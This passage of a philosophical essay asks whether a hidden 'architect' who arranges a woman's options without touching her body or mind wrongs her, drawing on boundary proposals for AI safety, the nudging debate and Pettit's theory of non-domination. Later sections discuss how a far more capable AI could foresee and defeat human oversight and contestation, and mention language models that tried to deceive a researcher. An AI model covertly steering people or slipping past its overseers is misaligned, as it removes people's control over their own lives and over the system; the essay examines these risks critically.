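Taken together, the walks might fall outside normal operating conditions. If chance decided how each walk went, the probability of ten in a row going the architect's way would be 1 in 1,024. A rule about operating conditions could flag such a run if it applied to whole histories. But the architect could rig the walks less heavily. If canal walks go well 70 percent of the time and park walks 30 percent, Ruth's habits will still take her along the canal on 66 percent of days. An observer would then need about 84 days of records, on average, to collect as much evidence against chance as in ten days of the original scheme. Some parks also drain badly for years, so the normal range has to include long runs of muddy walks.

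Choices that people make only once leave even less of a pattern. There are 1,140 ways to pick three employers out of twenty, and no set of three letters is inherently stranger than another. Only the architect's method of choosing Ruth's letters is unusual, and an observer could not discover it by examining what reached her senses.

Monks, soldiers and boarding-school pupils spend years in surroundings that somebody else has designed in detail. A stricter rule about whole histories would also count this as a boundary violation, though few people would call it one.

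The verdict on concrete is a more promising basis for protecting Ruth. Someone shut in by concrete discovers this through the senses, by pushing at a door that won't open. If the person's position counts as a perception, infiltration can remain zero. But davidad's model includes people's normal ability to move between nearby streets, so the model fails when concrete shuts them in. His verdict on free food also requires that people have "the typical amount of control" over whether to accept it. The model therefore describes some of what people can normally do, as well as how they respond to what they perceive.

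Suppose the model also predicted that people who look for a pottery class can usually find one. An architect who kept the class full would then pierce Ruth's boundary. Whoever builds the model has to decide how much ordinary control to include, and each addition extends the boundary further into her surroundings. The result also depends on what is already normal. As davidad pointed out, pouring more concrete around someone already imprisoned adds no prediction error. By the same reasoning, an architect who took over a city where people had long been unable to find what they looked for might not pierce anyone's boundary.

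### Too narrow or too wide

A reader in the same discussion argued that no choice of boundary would work. The reader suspected that, for any given definition, critics could easily find ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing the membrane, or else show that the definition was unworkable once other people had similar membranes. Someone could avoid the first problem by declaring that their membrane was their entire U.S. state, but then everyone's membranes would overlap and other people would have to pierce them constantly. The only way to tell permitted crossings from forbidden ones would be to ask what each person had implicitly agreed to, so the membrane would add nothing to a rule based on consent.

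Lakin answered that people may have boundaries at several distances, and that a boundary extending to property rights could cover the destruction of food. The person who had posed the test cases objected that their food sources belonged to a farmer. Others suggested that a person's boundary extends to whatever they care about or need to survive, or that families and friendships have their own boundaries. One participant wanted to combine all the possible boundaries in a weighted sum that gave individual humans most of the weight, but didn't explain how to calculate the weights.

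Property rights would do little to protect Ruth from steering, because the college owns its brochure and the dinner host owns the table. If the boundary rule protected property, it would stop Ruth from interfering with the things the architect uses to steer her.

Wider boundaries also lose some of the narrow one's appeal. A comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* pointed out that property rights and the sovereignty of towns vary with culture and law, so somebody has to choose among the possible boundaries. The commenter saw this as an advantage, because developers could build AI systems to respect the boundaries that the law already protects. But the commenter also found it hard to say what dose of a substance violates a boundary at the skin. Everyone breathes out carbon dioxide that others inhale, and a host may serve a guest a little alcohol or a lot. For similar reasons,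 Lakin no longer wanted to treat piercing as necessarily objective.

Lakin thought that people distracted by someone's speech should usually become less distractible. Lakin made exceptions for cases like an air horn in the ear, where society agrees to blame whoever sounded it. This view puts most of the burden on the person being influenced, which seems reasonable between equals but much less so when one party can predict nearly everything the other will do.

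Another participant objected that the reader had made a claim about every possible membrane without proving it. The discussion also produced a conjecture that partly supports the reader. According to this conjecture, a rule that specifies some property of the membrane without mentioning what is inside will very probably either let an adversary damage the inside or be so restrictive that the rule itself does damage. "Damage" here means a change for the worse by the preferences of the being inside. If the conjecture is right, designers can't tell whether a boundary is in the right place without knowing something about what people want, which the narrow view was meant to avoid.

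This dilemma is most damaging to the view that a boundary can guarantee safety. Because davidad thinks it can't, he can accept that the boundary is too narrow and add goals to deal with what it misses. That works for food and water, which are easy to specify. But a goal that dealt with steering would face the same difficulty of distinguishing the architect from a thoughtful friend.

### Newer versions of the view

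Neyman's proposal ran into a version of this problem in 2025. Besides keeping the peace, Neyman's night watchman would prevent "underhanded negotiation tactics", such as threatening to produce offensive pictures unless another country signs a deal. One reader replied that most negotiation is underhanded in some sense, since it uses leverage to change what the other side does. Another feared AI-assisted propaganda, but thought that separating legitimate from illegitimate influence was harder than drawing most of the other lines the system would have to police. Even violence was hard to define, and a third reader asked whether squatting counted.

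Meanwhile, davidad was changing his approach to AI safety. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he used to regard unsafe AI as "kind of like uranium" and wanted to contain it and extract only results that came with proofs of correctness. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that rapid AI progress had "fundamentally altered our path". The Safeguarded AI programme turned to general mathematical tools for checking AI systems, and davidad later moved from directing it to advising it.

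In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), davidad told Gabriel Alfour that the most advanced language models had come to understand what it means to be good, although they did not reliably act on it. Alfour replied that neither humans nor AI systems had discovered any such concept of good, and that the models regularly tried to deceive him. A minimal boundary rule was meant to make AI safe without first teaching it all of ethics, so developers have less need of one if davidad is right.

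His view of superpersuasion changed too. In 2024, davidad had suggested keeping superhuman systems from talking to people at all. When Alfour later asked about AI agents that could persuade 90 percent of people to do most things in under five minutes, davidad thought this ability would be good for them to have, provided that their morality became correspondingly robust.

He also told Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), that he expects independent minds to agree on valuing non-coercion. Ruth's architect satisfies that principle. But in the conversation with Alfour, he thought it moderately likely that a good superintelligence would change only a few things in the world at a time, to preserve "informed consent". Informed consent is a stricter standard than his definition of piercing. Ruth consented to the job, the lease and the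 evening course, but nobody informed her that someone else was deciding which ones she would find.

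## The nudging debate: whether steering that leaves options open respects the chooser

Governments and companies already steer people who don't know who arranged their options, though much less thoroughly than the architect steers Ruth. Since *Nudge* appeared in 2008, philosophers have argued about whether this disrespects people even when they keep all their options and end up better off. Most of their examples involve one nudge used on many strangers, such as a default pension plan or the placement of food in a cafeteria. Several of the arguments become stronger or weaker when the architect knows one person's habits exactly and can use thousands of nudges over her lifetime.

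### The case for nudging

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges mainly by arguing that people remain free to refuse them. An employee whose firm enrols her in a pension plan can leave it by ticking a box. The philosopher Yashar Saghai defines nudges to exclude any influence that people can't easily resist. Schmidt and Engelen think most nudges pass this test comfortably. They would call a cafeteria nudge a success if it raised apple consumption by 10 percent, even though 90 percent of customers would have resisted or ignored it.

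Nudges are also supposed to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves", in Thaler and Sunstein's phrase. Sunstein calls this means paternalism, because the nudger helps people reach goals they already have. Engelen and Ivanković, in *What I Really, Really Want*, give the example of someone committed to a healthier life but too sluggish to go for a run. A well-timed reminder might help them satisfy their "true preferences".

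This standard assumes that people have definite preferences for the nudger to serve. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that behavioural economics, the field that produced nudging, found that people have no stable ranking of their options. The objection allows that other people may sometimes know better, and Hausman (2018) had already accepted that a wise, well-informed big brother or sister who sought a person's good could make better decisions than the person does.

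Thaler and Sunstein add that since somebody has to arrange the options, as Carolyn did, they might as well arrange them to influence people for the better. Critics hold that deliberate influence is more objectionable than accidental influence. Even if the critics are wrong, it follows only that every choice needs some arrangement, not that all the arrangements in a person's life need to steer them in the same direction.

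In *Nudging and Its Discontents* (November 2026), Sunstein still defends nudges as preserving freedom of choice. He now sorts them into educative nudges, such as labels, warnings and reminders, and architectural ones, such as automatic enrolment in free school lunches. Most of the essay answers critics who think that nudges do too little or distract governments from stronger measures. Sunstein replies that nobody wants governments to rely on nudges alone, and that a few nudges have huge effects. He thinks the worst commercial nudges amount to manipulation. He also expects AI to make governments "much better at nudging" over the coming decades, often for better and sometimes for worse.

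That forecast casts doubt on how free the person is to refuse. Schmidt and Engelen call effectiveness a double-edged sword, since a nudge has to work to be worth using, but one that works too well is no longer easy to resist. The defence also assumes that people choose the goal they are steered toward. In another of Sunstein's examples, the GPS device, the driver can ignore the directions but also typed in the address. Ruth's architect steers her just as gently, but toward a goal she didn't set and doesn't know about.

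### Control over one's own deliberation

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch published the most influential objection in 2010. They argued that influences other than rational persuasion reduce people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes at length their comparison between a driver who wears a seat belt because the law requires it and a man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. Only the driver has chosen, though from a limited set of options. Hausman and Welch therefore found it "alarmingly intrusive" to shape people's choices for their own benefit. Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, also quotes their claim that undermining someone's control over their deliberation threatens liberty.

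In *Nudging and Autonomy*, Engelen and Nys (2020) reply that this sets the standard too high. If autonomy required reflection at every step, hardly any everyday decision would be autonomous, with or without nudges. Someone with an important job interview may get out of bed just to stop the alarm, yet is still doing what they wanted.

Engelen and Nys distinguish setting your own goals, which they call autonomy, from managing to reach them, which they call autocracy, a term they take from Kant. They imagine a cafeteria that makes its vegetarian dishes more prominent. This helps a committed vegetarian who finds meat tempting stick to her own goal, and a committed meat eater will usually ignore the display. It mainly affects customers who haven't made up their minds, so it doesn't override a decision of theirs, and without it some other feature of the room would have influenced their choice.

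To judge such cases, Engelen and Nys propose "perimeters of autonomy", the limits of what a person can choose while still living by their values. A vegetarian's values rule out lamb chops but allow both lentils and aubergines, so a supermarket that gets her to buy the lentils stays within her perimeters. They concede that the supermarket may be exploiting the fact that her values allow either, and that this may be manipulation, but they don't think it reduces her autonomy.

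Ruth's perimeters are wide. She would be content with teaching, hospital work, law or brewing, so an architect who picked any of these for her would stay within her perimeters. On this view, what happened to her either wasn't wrong or was wrong for some reason other than a loss of autonomy.

The philosopher David Enoch, by contrast, argues in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2024) that every nudge that works takes away some of the person's autonomy, even if it is gentle, open and helpful. He starts from two values, sovereignty (having the final say over what you do) and non-alienation (living in line with your deep commitments). Suppose a man keeps kosher but finds bacon hard to resist, and the owner of his cafeteria moves the bacon away from eye level to help him. When the man passes it up, he is living by his commitments, and he keeps his sovereignty because he could still have taken it.

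He loses the connection between having the say and living by his commitments. If he had resisted the bacon at eye level, the explanation would have been that the choice was his and he keeps kosher. Now any good explanation of why he didn't eat it has to mention the owner. Enoch compares him to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by luck rather than because of his skill. For Enoch, full autonomy means living by your commitments because you had the say.

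On this account, autonomy comes in degrees, and the stronger the nudge, the less autonomy the person has. If almost nobody ever leaves a pension default, the default, rather than the savers, explains nearly all of the saving. People lose less autonomy when they know about a nudge, but they still lose some. Nudging is not always wrong, because whether it is wrong depends on what people owe each other. Enoch describes someone who raises the subject of holidays only after a good dinner, when their partner is most likely to give way. Doing this once might not matter much, but a relationship in which almost every exchange worked this way would clearly fall short of respect.

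By Enoch's test, the architect clearly explains Ruth's choice better than her own preferences do. She did take the hospital job because she liked it best of the three, but if she had been more cautious or fonder of money, the architect would have changed the letters and she would be running the same department. Enoch also thinks that an employer who keeps someone in a job by making sure no others are available makes the decision to stay much less autonomous. This point applies to the missing teaching posts without any appeal to psychology.

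The weak point of this account is that what counts as a good explanation depends on who is asking and what they already assume. People explaining an ordinary house fire don't mention oxygen, because everyone takes it for granted. Enoch allows that if everyone took constant nudging for granted, they might leave it out of their explanations too. Yet it would be odd if nudging did less damage to autonomy just because it had become universal. He suspects that only some contexts should count, but isn't sure how to say which.

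### Whether nudges manipulate

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff objected in 2012 that nudges are manipulative because they deliberately bypass people's reasoning and work through their known biases. In 2013, Martin Wilkinson described manipulation as influence that subverts and insults a person's autonomous decision-making, though he did not think that every nudge does this. Manipulation can also be done openly. Schmidt and Engelen point out that a hypnotist can announce what is about to happen and still manipulate the volunteer.

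How the charge applies to Ruth depends on whether someone can manipulate a person just by changing her options. Joseph Raz thought not. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that coercion takes options away, while manipulation leaves them alone and perverts the way a person reaches decisions or forms preferences. The bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp defined manipulation more broadly in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), to include influencing someone without coercion by altering either the choices actually available or how the person perceives them. They thought the seriousness of the manipulation depends on how easily the person can resist it.

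This disagreement hardly matters for nudges, which change how the options are presented and leave the options alone, but it matters a great deal for curated menus. When the architect keeps Ruth from noticing teaching posts, Ruth still compares the remaining jobs exactly as she would have compared any others. Her way of deciding hasn't been perverted, so this isn't manipulation by Raz's definition, though it plainly is by Faden and Beauchamp's. An architect who wanted to avoid manipulation in Raz's sense could give up framing and defaults and use only menus, which give more control anyway.

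Raz could object in another way, since he also thought that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options and independence from the will of others. Three decent job offers are probably an adequate range. Independence is a more promising basis for the objection, and Enoch notes that Raz thought coercion damages autonomy more than an equal but unintended narrowing of someone's options. But the objection would then be about whose will Ruth's life follows, and no longer about any fault in how she decides.

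Neil Levy defends nudges by denying that they bypass reasoning. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms that exist to respond to reasons of that kind. According to Parmer's reconstruction in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (2023), Levy holds that to reason is to respond appropriately to whatever considerations stand out. Any mechanism with this function is therefore a reasoning mechanism, even if it is fast and unconscious. Nudges work through such mechanisms, so a nudge offers the person a reason. For example, a pension default set by an expert may amount to a recommendation, and people often do well to follow experts' recommendations. Levy concludes that refusing to nudge can itself threaten autonomy, by keeping good reasons from people.

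Parmer likes the direction of the argument but finds a gap in it. A tobacco advertisement can highlight that attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy would say that the mechanism has misfired. Parmer replies that we need to know how the mechanism normally works to judge whether it has misfired, and that calling it fast, effortless and unconscious describes only its symptoms.

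Ruth's case raises a separate problem, because all the reasons she receives are good ones. The hospital does pay well, and the people at dinner are good company, but she never hears the equally good reasons for teaching. Someone who responds perfectly to every reason she receives will still end up where another person wants if that person chooses the reasons. Levy's defence can therefore be right about every nudge in Ruth's life without showing that the whole arrangement respects her.

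### Reasoning well toward someone else's goal

Parmer's own analysis explains how this can happen, starting from heuristics, which are simple rules for making decisions based on a few considerations. One is to satisfice, or take the first option that is good enough. Another, the status quo heuristic, is to do nothing if you don't know enough to make an informed decision. People are disposed to use such rules, and Parmer describes nudging as a process in which one of these dispositions takes effect.

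Suppose Ruth starts at the hospital and receives a form for choosing a pension plan, with one plan already ticked.

1. **The nudge enables the disposition.** Because one plan is already ticked, Ruth is able to do nothing and still end up with a pension. If the form had forced her to choose, she couldn't have used the status quo heuristic.
2. **Her own judgement triggers it.** She reads the form and concludes that she doesn't know enough about pensions to choose between the plans. In Parmer's terms, she is now nudged. The tick didn't trigger the disposition by itself, and a colleague who understood pensions might have seen the same form without being nudged.
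3. **The disposition shows itself in action.** She leaves the tick where it is. This last step isn't inevitable, because she might have decided to spend an evening reading about pensions.

Ruth can meet both of Parmer's requirements for reasoning well while nudged. First, the rule a person follows has to be good for the situation. Nobody has the time or memory to weigh every relevant consideration, so a sensible standard has to allow some shortcuts. If an expert chose the default, leaving it alone is better than guessing. Second, the rule should connect with what the person regards as a reason. Voting for the first name on the ballot fails this test even if the first candidate happens to be the best, since few voters would call a candidate's place on the list a reason to vote for them.

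Second, Ruth has to be flexible about using the rule. She might have a stronger reason to do something else, for instance if she thinks the best plan is much better than the rest. She might also have what philosophers call an exclusionary reason, which cancels another reason instead of outweighing it. If she suspected that whoever ticked the box was thinking of their own commission, the tick would no longer count in the plan's favour. Parmer admits that nobody seems to have directly tested whether such thoughts stop people from following a nudge.

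Parmer turns this defence of nudging into design specifications. A responsible nudge should enable a good rule, engage the person's own view of what matters, and let the person do otherwise when they see reason to.

But a designer who meets all of these can still rely on people to reason their way to the result the designer wants. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts high-profit snacks at the entrance and low-profit ones by the tills. Prices are about the same, but the snacks at the entrance are worse. Many customers are satisficers, who take the first snack that is good enough. The grocer gets what he wants because these customers are reasoning well.

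The customers' motives can pass any of the various tests philosophers have proposed for whether a motive is a person's own, such as whether the person endorses it or, on reflection, would have resisted acquiring it. The grocer's scheme works better when they do pass, because people rarely interrupt a motive they are comfortable with. Parmer concludes that the grocer leaves his customers' self-guidance intact and uses it to undermine their autonomy in some other respect.

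This comes closer to Ruth's situation than anything else in the nudging debate. But the grocer's customers end up with worse snacks, so it is easy to see why they might complain, while Ruth may have a better career than she would have found alone. If she does, the objection has to rest entirely on the amount of control, and Parmer says little about when control is objectionable if it leaves people better off.

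### Adding up many nudges

The claim that nudges are weak and easy to resist comes from looking at them one at a time. Suppose Ruth makes a hundred small choices between the ages of twenty-five and thirty-five, each of which draws her toward hospital management or away from it. She ends up in hospital management if more than half draw her toward it. If each choice is equally likely to go either way, the chance of this is 46 percent.

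In ordinary surroundings, other people and accidents also push her. If each push shifts the probability of a choice by ten percentage points in a random direction, her overall chance of ending up in hospital management is still 46 percent, because the pushes tend to cancel out. If one architect instead turns all hundred pushes toward the hospital, without making any of them stronger, each choice goes the architect's way with probability 0.6, and her overall chance rises to 97 percent. On average, the architect has changed only about ten of her hundred choices. A casino makes a steady profit from a small edge on each bet in the same way.

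This weakens the argument that choice architecture is unavoidable. Influences of roughly this strength may be unavoidable, but someone has to plan for them to push in the same direction.

The architect can also try again, and only one attempt has to succeed. If each nudge toward applying for a particular job has an independent 10 percent chance of working on Ruth, the chance that at least one works is slightly better than even after seven attempts and 90 percent after twenty-two.

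Exact knowledge of a person makes even more difference. An average effect of 10 percent might mean that everyone is slightly susceptible, or that a tenth of people always go along and the rest never do. If ten nudges each always worked on a different tenth of the population and never on anyone else, each would look weak in a trial, but an architect who knew which nudge worked on whom could steer everybody. Schmidt and Engelen's reassurance about the 90 percent who ignore the apples therefore doesn't apply to an architect who knows Ruth, because this architect would use a different nudge on her.

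Such an architect also has less need to exploit biases. If Ruth overcame all of hers, a well-chosen menu would still get her into the hospital. The complaint that nudgers exploit faulty reasoning, which is central to Grüne-Yanoff's objection, therefore applies poorly to the most capable architects. Parmer's worry becomes more serious, since Ruth may be more predictable the better she reasons. Enoch's does too, because if her choice can be predicted almost perfectly, her own say explains very little of the outcome.

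Engelen and Nys's reply is harder to extend to a whole life. They deliberately leave long-term effects aside, though they acknowledge in a note that repeatedly steering a person in one direction might gradually erode their ability to set goals. Their account also includes a way this could happen. A meat eater who picks the prominent vegetarian dish may decide afterward that he must like that sort of food. Engelen and Nys regard this as an ordinary change of mind, which is surely right for a single lunch.

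Over many years, though, the perimeters themselves can move. Suppose that each time Ruth takes on a little more management and a little less contact with patients, her values shift slightly to match. Each step is within her perimeters when she takes it, but by thirty-five she may be living in a way that her values at twenty-five would have ruled out. To say whether her autonomy survived, Engelen and Nys would have to choose between her earlier and later values. Schubert's (2015) concept of "agency" fits this problem better than autonomy in single decisions. He means a person's capacity to constitute herself as an agent, which is a lifelong task, and an architect who influences a hundred choices in the same direction takes part in it.

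### Exit, publicity and endorsement

Defenders of nudging rely on easy exit, publicity and the chooser's own endorsement to keep it respectful. Each safeguard works reasonably well in a cafeteria but is much less effective against Ruth's architect.

Easy exit protects people whose behaviour the nudger can't foresee. An official who sets a pension default has to expect that some employees will leave it, and can't choose who. Ruth's architect can foresee which defaults she will leave and can avoid using them. She could reject any of the remaining defaults in a minute, but she won't. When she does opt out of something, the architect has already allowed for it, and she usually moves to another option that the architect has arranged. To escape, she would have to leave the whole arrangement, perhaps by moving to another city, and she has no reason to do that unless she knows the arrangement exists.

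Publicity is meant to give her that knowledge. Enoch imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the door explaining that the salads are at eye level and the fries just below. One such sign is easy to read and act on, but if Ruth received fifty notices a day, reading them at fifteen seconds each would take about 76 hours a year. Most would report minor changes, such as a bench being moved, and none would mention the hospital. There is also some evidence that nudges can keep working after people learn about them. Schmidt examines an objection from critics who fear that nudges are too inconspicuous for citizens to control.

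Disclosure would do more if the architect had to tell Ruth the target, and that the arrangements will change if she resists. She would then have the exclusionary reason that Parmer describes, and could discount a letter or a seating plan because of who was behind it. If she would refuse any career that someone else had picked for her, the architect would fail. This rule would limit the architect to targets that Ruth accepts when she hears about them. The architect would still choose when and how to tell her. Enoch gives the example of an employer who gives staff excellent reasons to save more, but in a deep voice because people supposedly trust deep voices.

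Endorsement appeals directly to the chooser's own judgement, but it provides almost no check when the architect can predict and arrange it. Engelen and Nys suggest asking whether people would feel alienated from their preferences if they learned where these came from, and they expect that most supermarket shoppers would not. If the architect asks Ruth at thirty-five whether she is glad of her career, her "yes" will be sincere, but the architect could predict it before she arrived and would have rejected any plan that ended in regret.

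Ruth's endorsement means more at twenty-five, before the architect has influenced her. If she had hired the architect to get her into hospital management, she would be much like Enoch when he leaves his chocolate in the department office to avoid eating it. Enoch thinks even this involves a small loss of autonomy, but he doesn't consider it wrong, and he says the same of many nudges that people know about and consent to. Ruth's consent would be hard to keep current, though. She might want the right to cancel each year, but she would make that decision too in surroundings the architect controls.

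## The view that the power to arrange choices is itself the wrong

Suppose the architect has the same power over Ruth's letters, streets and seating plans as before, but has taken a liking to her and leaves everything to chance. Nothing has crossed her boundary, and nobody has nudged or manipulated her. Philosophers in the republican tradition would still call her unfree, because the architect could start steering her at any time without asking anyone.

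"Republican" here refers to the ancient Roman republic. The Romans contrasted free citizens with slaves, and a slave whose master let him do as he liked was still a slave. *Domination and Subordination*, by the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), is a recent statement of a theory that starts from this contrast. Pettit first outlined the theory in 1996 as "anti-power" and renamed it freedom as non-domination a year later.

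### Power that nobody uses

For Pettit, someone interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Anyone with the power to interfere at will dominates the person in that choice, whether or not they use it. His example is an employer who can fire staff for speaking out about politics but lets them say what they like at election time. Because the staff still speak only by the employer's permission, Pettit doesn't count their latitude as liberty.

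Power over another person's choices is a problem even when the person who holds it means well. In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Even if he were entirely kind and regretted having this power, she would still depend on his staying kind.

Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and which contracts to sign. People have enough protection in these choices if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which he calls the eyeball test. The test depends on whether Ruth has good reason to fear the architect, even though she has never heard of this person and feels no fear. Pettit holds that people can live under someone's power without knowing it. If Ruth found out at thirty-five, she would be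 right to think she had been unfree for ten years. The architect, however, must know about the power to have it.

### Interference on either side of the boundary

Each of Pettit's ways of interfering has a form that crosses Ruth's boundary and a form that doesn't:

| Way of interfering | Crosses the boundary | Stays outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an option | Locking Ruth in the hospital | Seeing to it that no school offers her a post |
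| Replacing an option | Beating her if she takes a teaching job | Rerouting the bus so that the school is two hours away |
| Misrepresenting an option | Drugging her so that teaching seems frightening | Sending her a letter that lies about teachers' pay |

A rule that forbids only crossing a person's boundary permits others to control that person's surroundings, even by lying about pay. Republican political philosophers object to both kinds of act, and to anyone having the power to do either at will.

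Ruth's architect mostly relies on agenda-setting, which Pettit counts as a way of removing options. Gentler nudges are harder to classify because, as Nissan-Rozen argues in *Libertarian Paternalism and Susan Hurley's Political Philosophy*, it is often unclear where an option ends and its surroundings begin. In a standard example of a nudge, Schiphol airport in Amsterdam painted flies on its urinals. But a man who hates urinating on pictures of living creatures has lost an option, the urinal without a picture.

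Pettit handles such cases by asking whether the difference matters to the chooser or by convention. Writing to a newspaper by email is usually the same option as writing by post. By this test, changing Ruth's pension default replaces an option only if she or her society cares which plan was preselected. A pay rise at the hospital is also a borderline case, since Pettit describes replacement mainly as adding a burden or penalty. The missing teaching posts are a much clearer case, because Ruth would have taken one.

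### Rousseau's tutor

In *Emile, or Education* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagines a tutor who guides a boy from birth to manhood, "when he needs no guide but himself". The tutor's rules are meant to give children "more real liberty and less power". Rousseau reasons that children who learn early to want only what they can get by their own efforts will hardly miss what they can't. He also urges mothers to "raise a wall round your child's soul", which would keep out everyone's influence except the mother's.

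In Book II of *Emile*, Rousseau says the pupil should always believe that he is the master, while the tutor really is. The pupil should do only what he wants, but want only what the tutor wants him to do, and the tutor should foresee every step he takes. Rousseau writes that no subjection is so complete as one that keeps the appearance of freedom, because it captures the will itself.

In one of his stories, a different boy insists on going out whenever he pleases. The tutor finally lets him go alone, after arranging for the neighbours to make unflattering remarks as he passes and for a friend to follow out of sight. The boy comes home humbled, unaware that the tutor planned the lesson.

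This would not count as crossing the boy's boundary under either Critch's measure or davidad's definition, because hearing a few rude remarks is ordinary.

Republicans object that the tutor can arrange the pupil's choices whenever he likes. If he stopped for a year, he would exert no control in that time, and even a measure designed to detect steering would read zero, but the pupil would still have a master. To them, it doesn't matter that the tutor means well or that the boy turns out well. Rousseau himself thought that dependence on other people harms freedom but dependence on things does not. The tutor gets around this by making his own will look like the way things are.

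The obvious defence of the tutor is that his pupil is a child. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents can't avoid dominating their children, because removing every power parents could misuse would deprive children of intimacy and adequate care. Gheaus concludes that parents should raise children in the least dominating way they can. A tutor who scripts the neighbours' conversation probably doesn't meet this standard, but his power is at least supposed to end when the pupil grows up. The architect's power over Ruth begins when she is twenty-five and has no end date.

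### Schmidt's conditions for a power to nudge

Critics of nudging had argued that giving governments the power to nudge would by itself make citizens less free. In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) takes this republican worry seriously but thinks governments can meet it. In his terms, a power over someone is "alien control" only if that person doesn't control the power.

He borrows Pettit's example of someone who wants to eat less sugar and gives their partner the key to the sweet cupboard, but can get it back on 24 hours' notice. The partner interferes by keeping the cupboard locked but doesn't dominate, because they hold the key on the other person's terms. This requires continuing control and not just consent, since people can consent to a power and then lose all say over it.

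Control doesn't have to be constant. A rider can control a horse with slack reins by being ready to pull if it turns the wrong way. Similarly, citizens can control a policy they never think about if they or their representatives would step in when it went wrong.

To do that, they have to be able to see what the government is doing. Announcing the general type of nudge isn't enough. Thaler and Sunstein reject subliminal advertising even if a government announces it, because nobody could monitor it. But Schmidt thinks requiring people to notice every nudge as it happens would be too demanding. He adopts the philosopher Luc Bovens's standard that a watchful person making a reasonable effort could detect a particular nudge and understand the intention behind it. Schmidt argues that most nudges should pass, since they are easier to understand than drug approvals or European farm subsidies, which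 also shape what people can buy.

Citizens must then be able to contest and change what they see, through elections, courts and public-interest groups. Schmidt points out that nudges are cheap enough for a school or hospital to run its own, overseen by student representatives or an ethics board.

He also argues that because companies already nudge people without meeting either condition, an accountable government can reduce alien control by nudging more. It can require plain cigarette packets and stricter default privacy settings, or put traffic-light labels on food. Ruth might benefit from a public architect of this kind if it were as effective as the private one.

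### When the architect outthinks those who check it

All of this works best when those who check are about as clever as the people they check. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government generally depend on this assumption, which has gone unexamined because it has always been true.

Because Ruth's three letters look ordinary, a watchful person in her position would need the architect's plans in a form she could follow, and some reason to believe they were the real ones. If the architect wrote the explanation, it would have designed that for her to read too.

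Contesting the plans is harder still. The experts in a consumer group can argue with a ministry because they know roughly as much as its officials do. If the architect were far more capable than they are, they would have to accept its forecasts of where every alternative would have led, or reject them without being able to say what was wrong. Rost notes that contestation in Pettit's sense requires that people can tell when an interference is arbitrary.

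A rider with slack reins is in control only if they notice when the horse turns. The architect can foresee what people would refuse and avoid it, as with Ruth's defaults. It also influences what they notice and want, and a rider whose destination the horse has chosen isn't in control, however contented. Even a right to shut the architect down helps only if people can tell when to use it. Rost adds that using such a right mustn't require abilities that its holders lack.

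Adding more checks may help less than it seems to. Suppose a court, an auditor and a citizens' panel each miss one abuse in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one abuse in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same software to interpret the architect's plans, and the software misses one abuse in ten, one in ten gets past them all. Rost expects safeguards that work independently among humans to weaken together in this way, because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. He thinks better institutions could limit which matters a superintelligent authority handles, but that domination under a permanent gap in ability calls for new moral theory.

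### Whether the mind's existence is the offence

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a disaster however kind the owners were. He argues that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that those who hold it must justify themselves and can be stopped if they fail. He assumes that a superintelligence could thwart any attempt to stop it, and concludes that people should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

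This conclusion makes the republican view look too strong. The architect can choose how to behave, but if its ability alone makes it a master, nothing it does could answer the objection. Luck argues this by replacing the AI with God. A perfectly good God could also interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him, so by the same argument people should hope he doesn't exist. They should also hope there are no benevolent, very advanced aliens.

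Luck would rather give up the idea that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI that can overrule humanity stops the attack, and Luck thinks this future is better than one in which the AI cannot intervene. He therefore proposes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while something could still stop them for the right reasons.

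The example shows that a dominating power can do good, and republicans can accept that. But "for the right reasons" describes the AI's motives, and Pettit's complaint about Torvald applies even when his motives are excellent. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator.

Pettit has a better reply, which he developed after Niko Kolodny accused republicans of worrying about mere possibilities. Pettit distinguishes the power someone already has to interfere with you (it is possible *for* them to interfere) from the risk that someone will gain that power (it is possible *that* they will). A brilliant mind with no access to Ruth's city poses a risk to her but doesn't dominate her. The architect dominates her through its hold over her letters, streets and lease, and others could in principle take that hold away without getting rid of the architect. This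 reply fails if the mind could gain access whenever it wanted, as Sparrow assumes, because it would then already have the power.

Pettit also separates complaint from blame. When a new technology makes people's skills worthless and leaves them at the mercy of others, there may be nobody to blame, but those people still have a complaint against the state if it could help and doesn't. Similarly, Ruth could complain to whoever put the architect in charge of her city, even if the architect had behaved perfectly.

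### Limits on the architect's position

A state can't avoid interfering with its citizens, so Pettit asks what would stop it from dominating them. It would have to let them leave, treat like cases alike and answer to them for the general rules it chooses. Treating like cases alike would hamper Ruth's architect most, since its methods depend on designing surroundings for one person. If every applicant with her qualifications had to receive the same letters, the architect couldn't pick three just for her. It could still choose general rules for their effect on her, such as closing a street to everyone.

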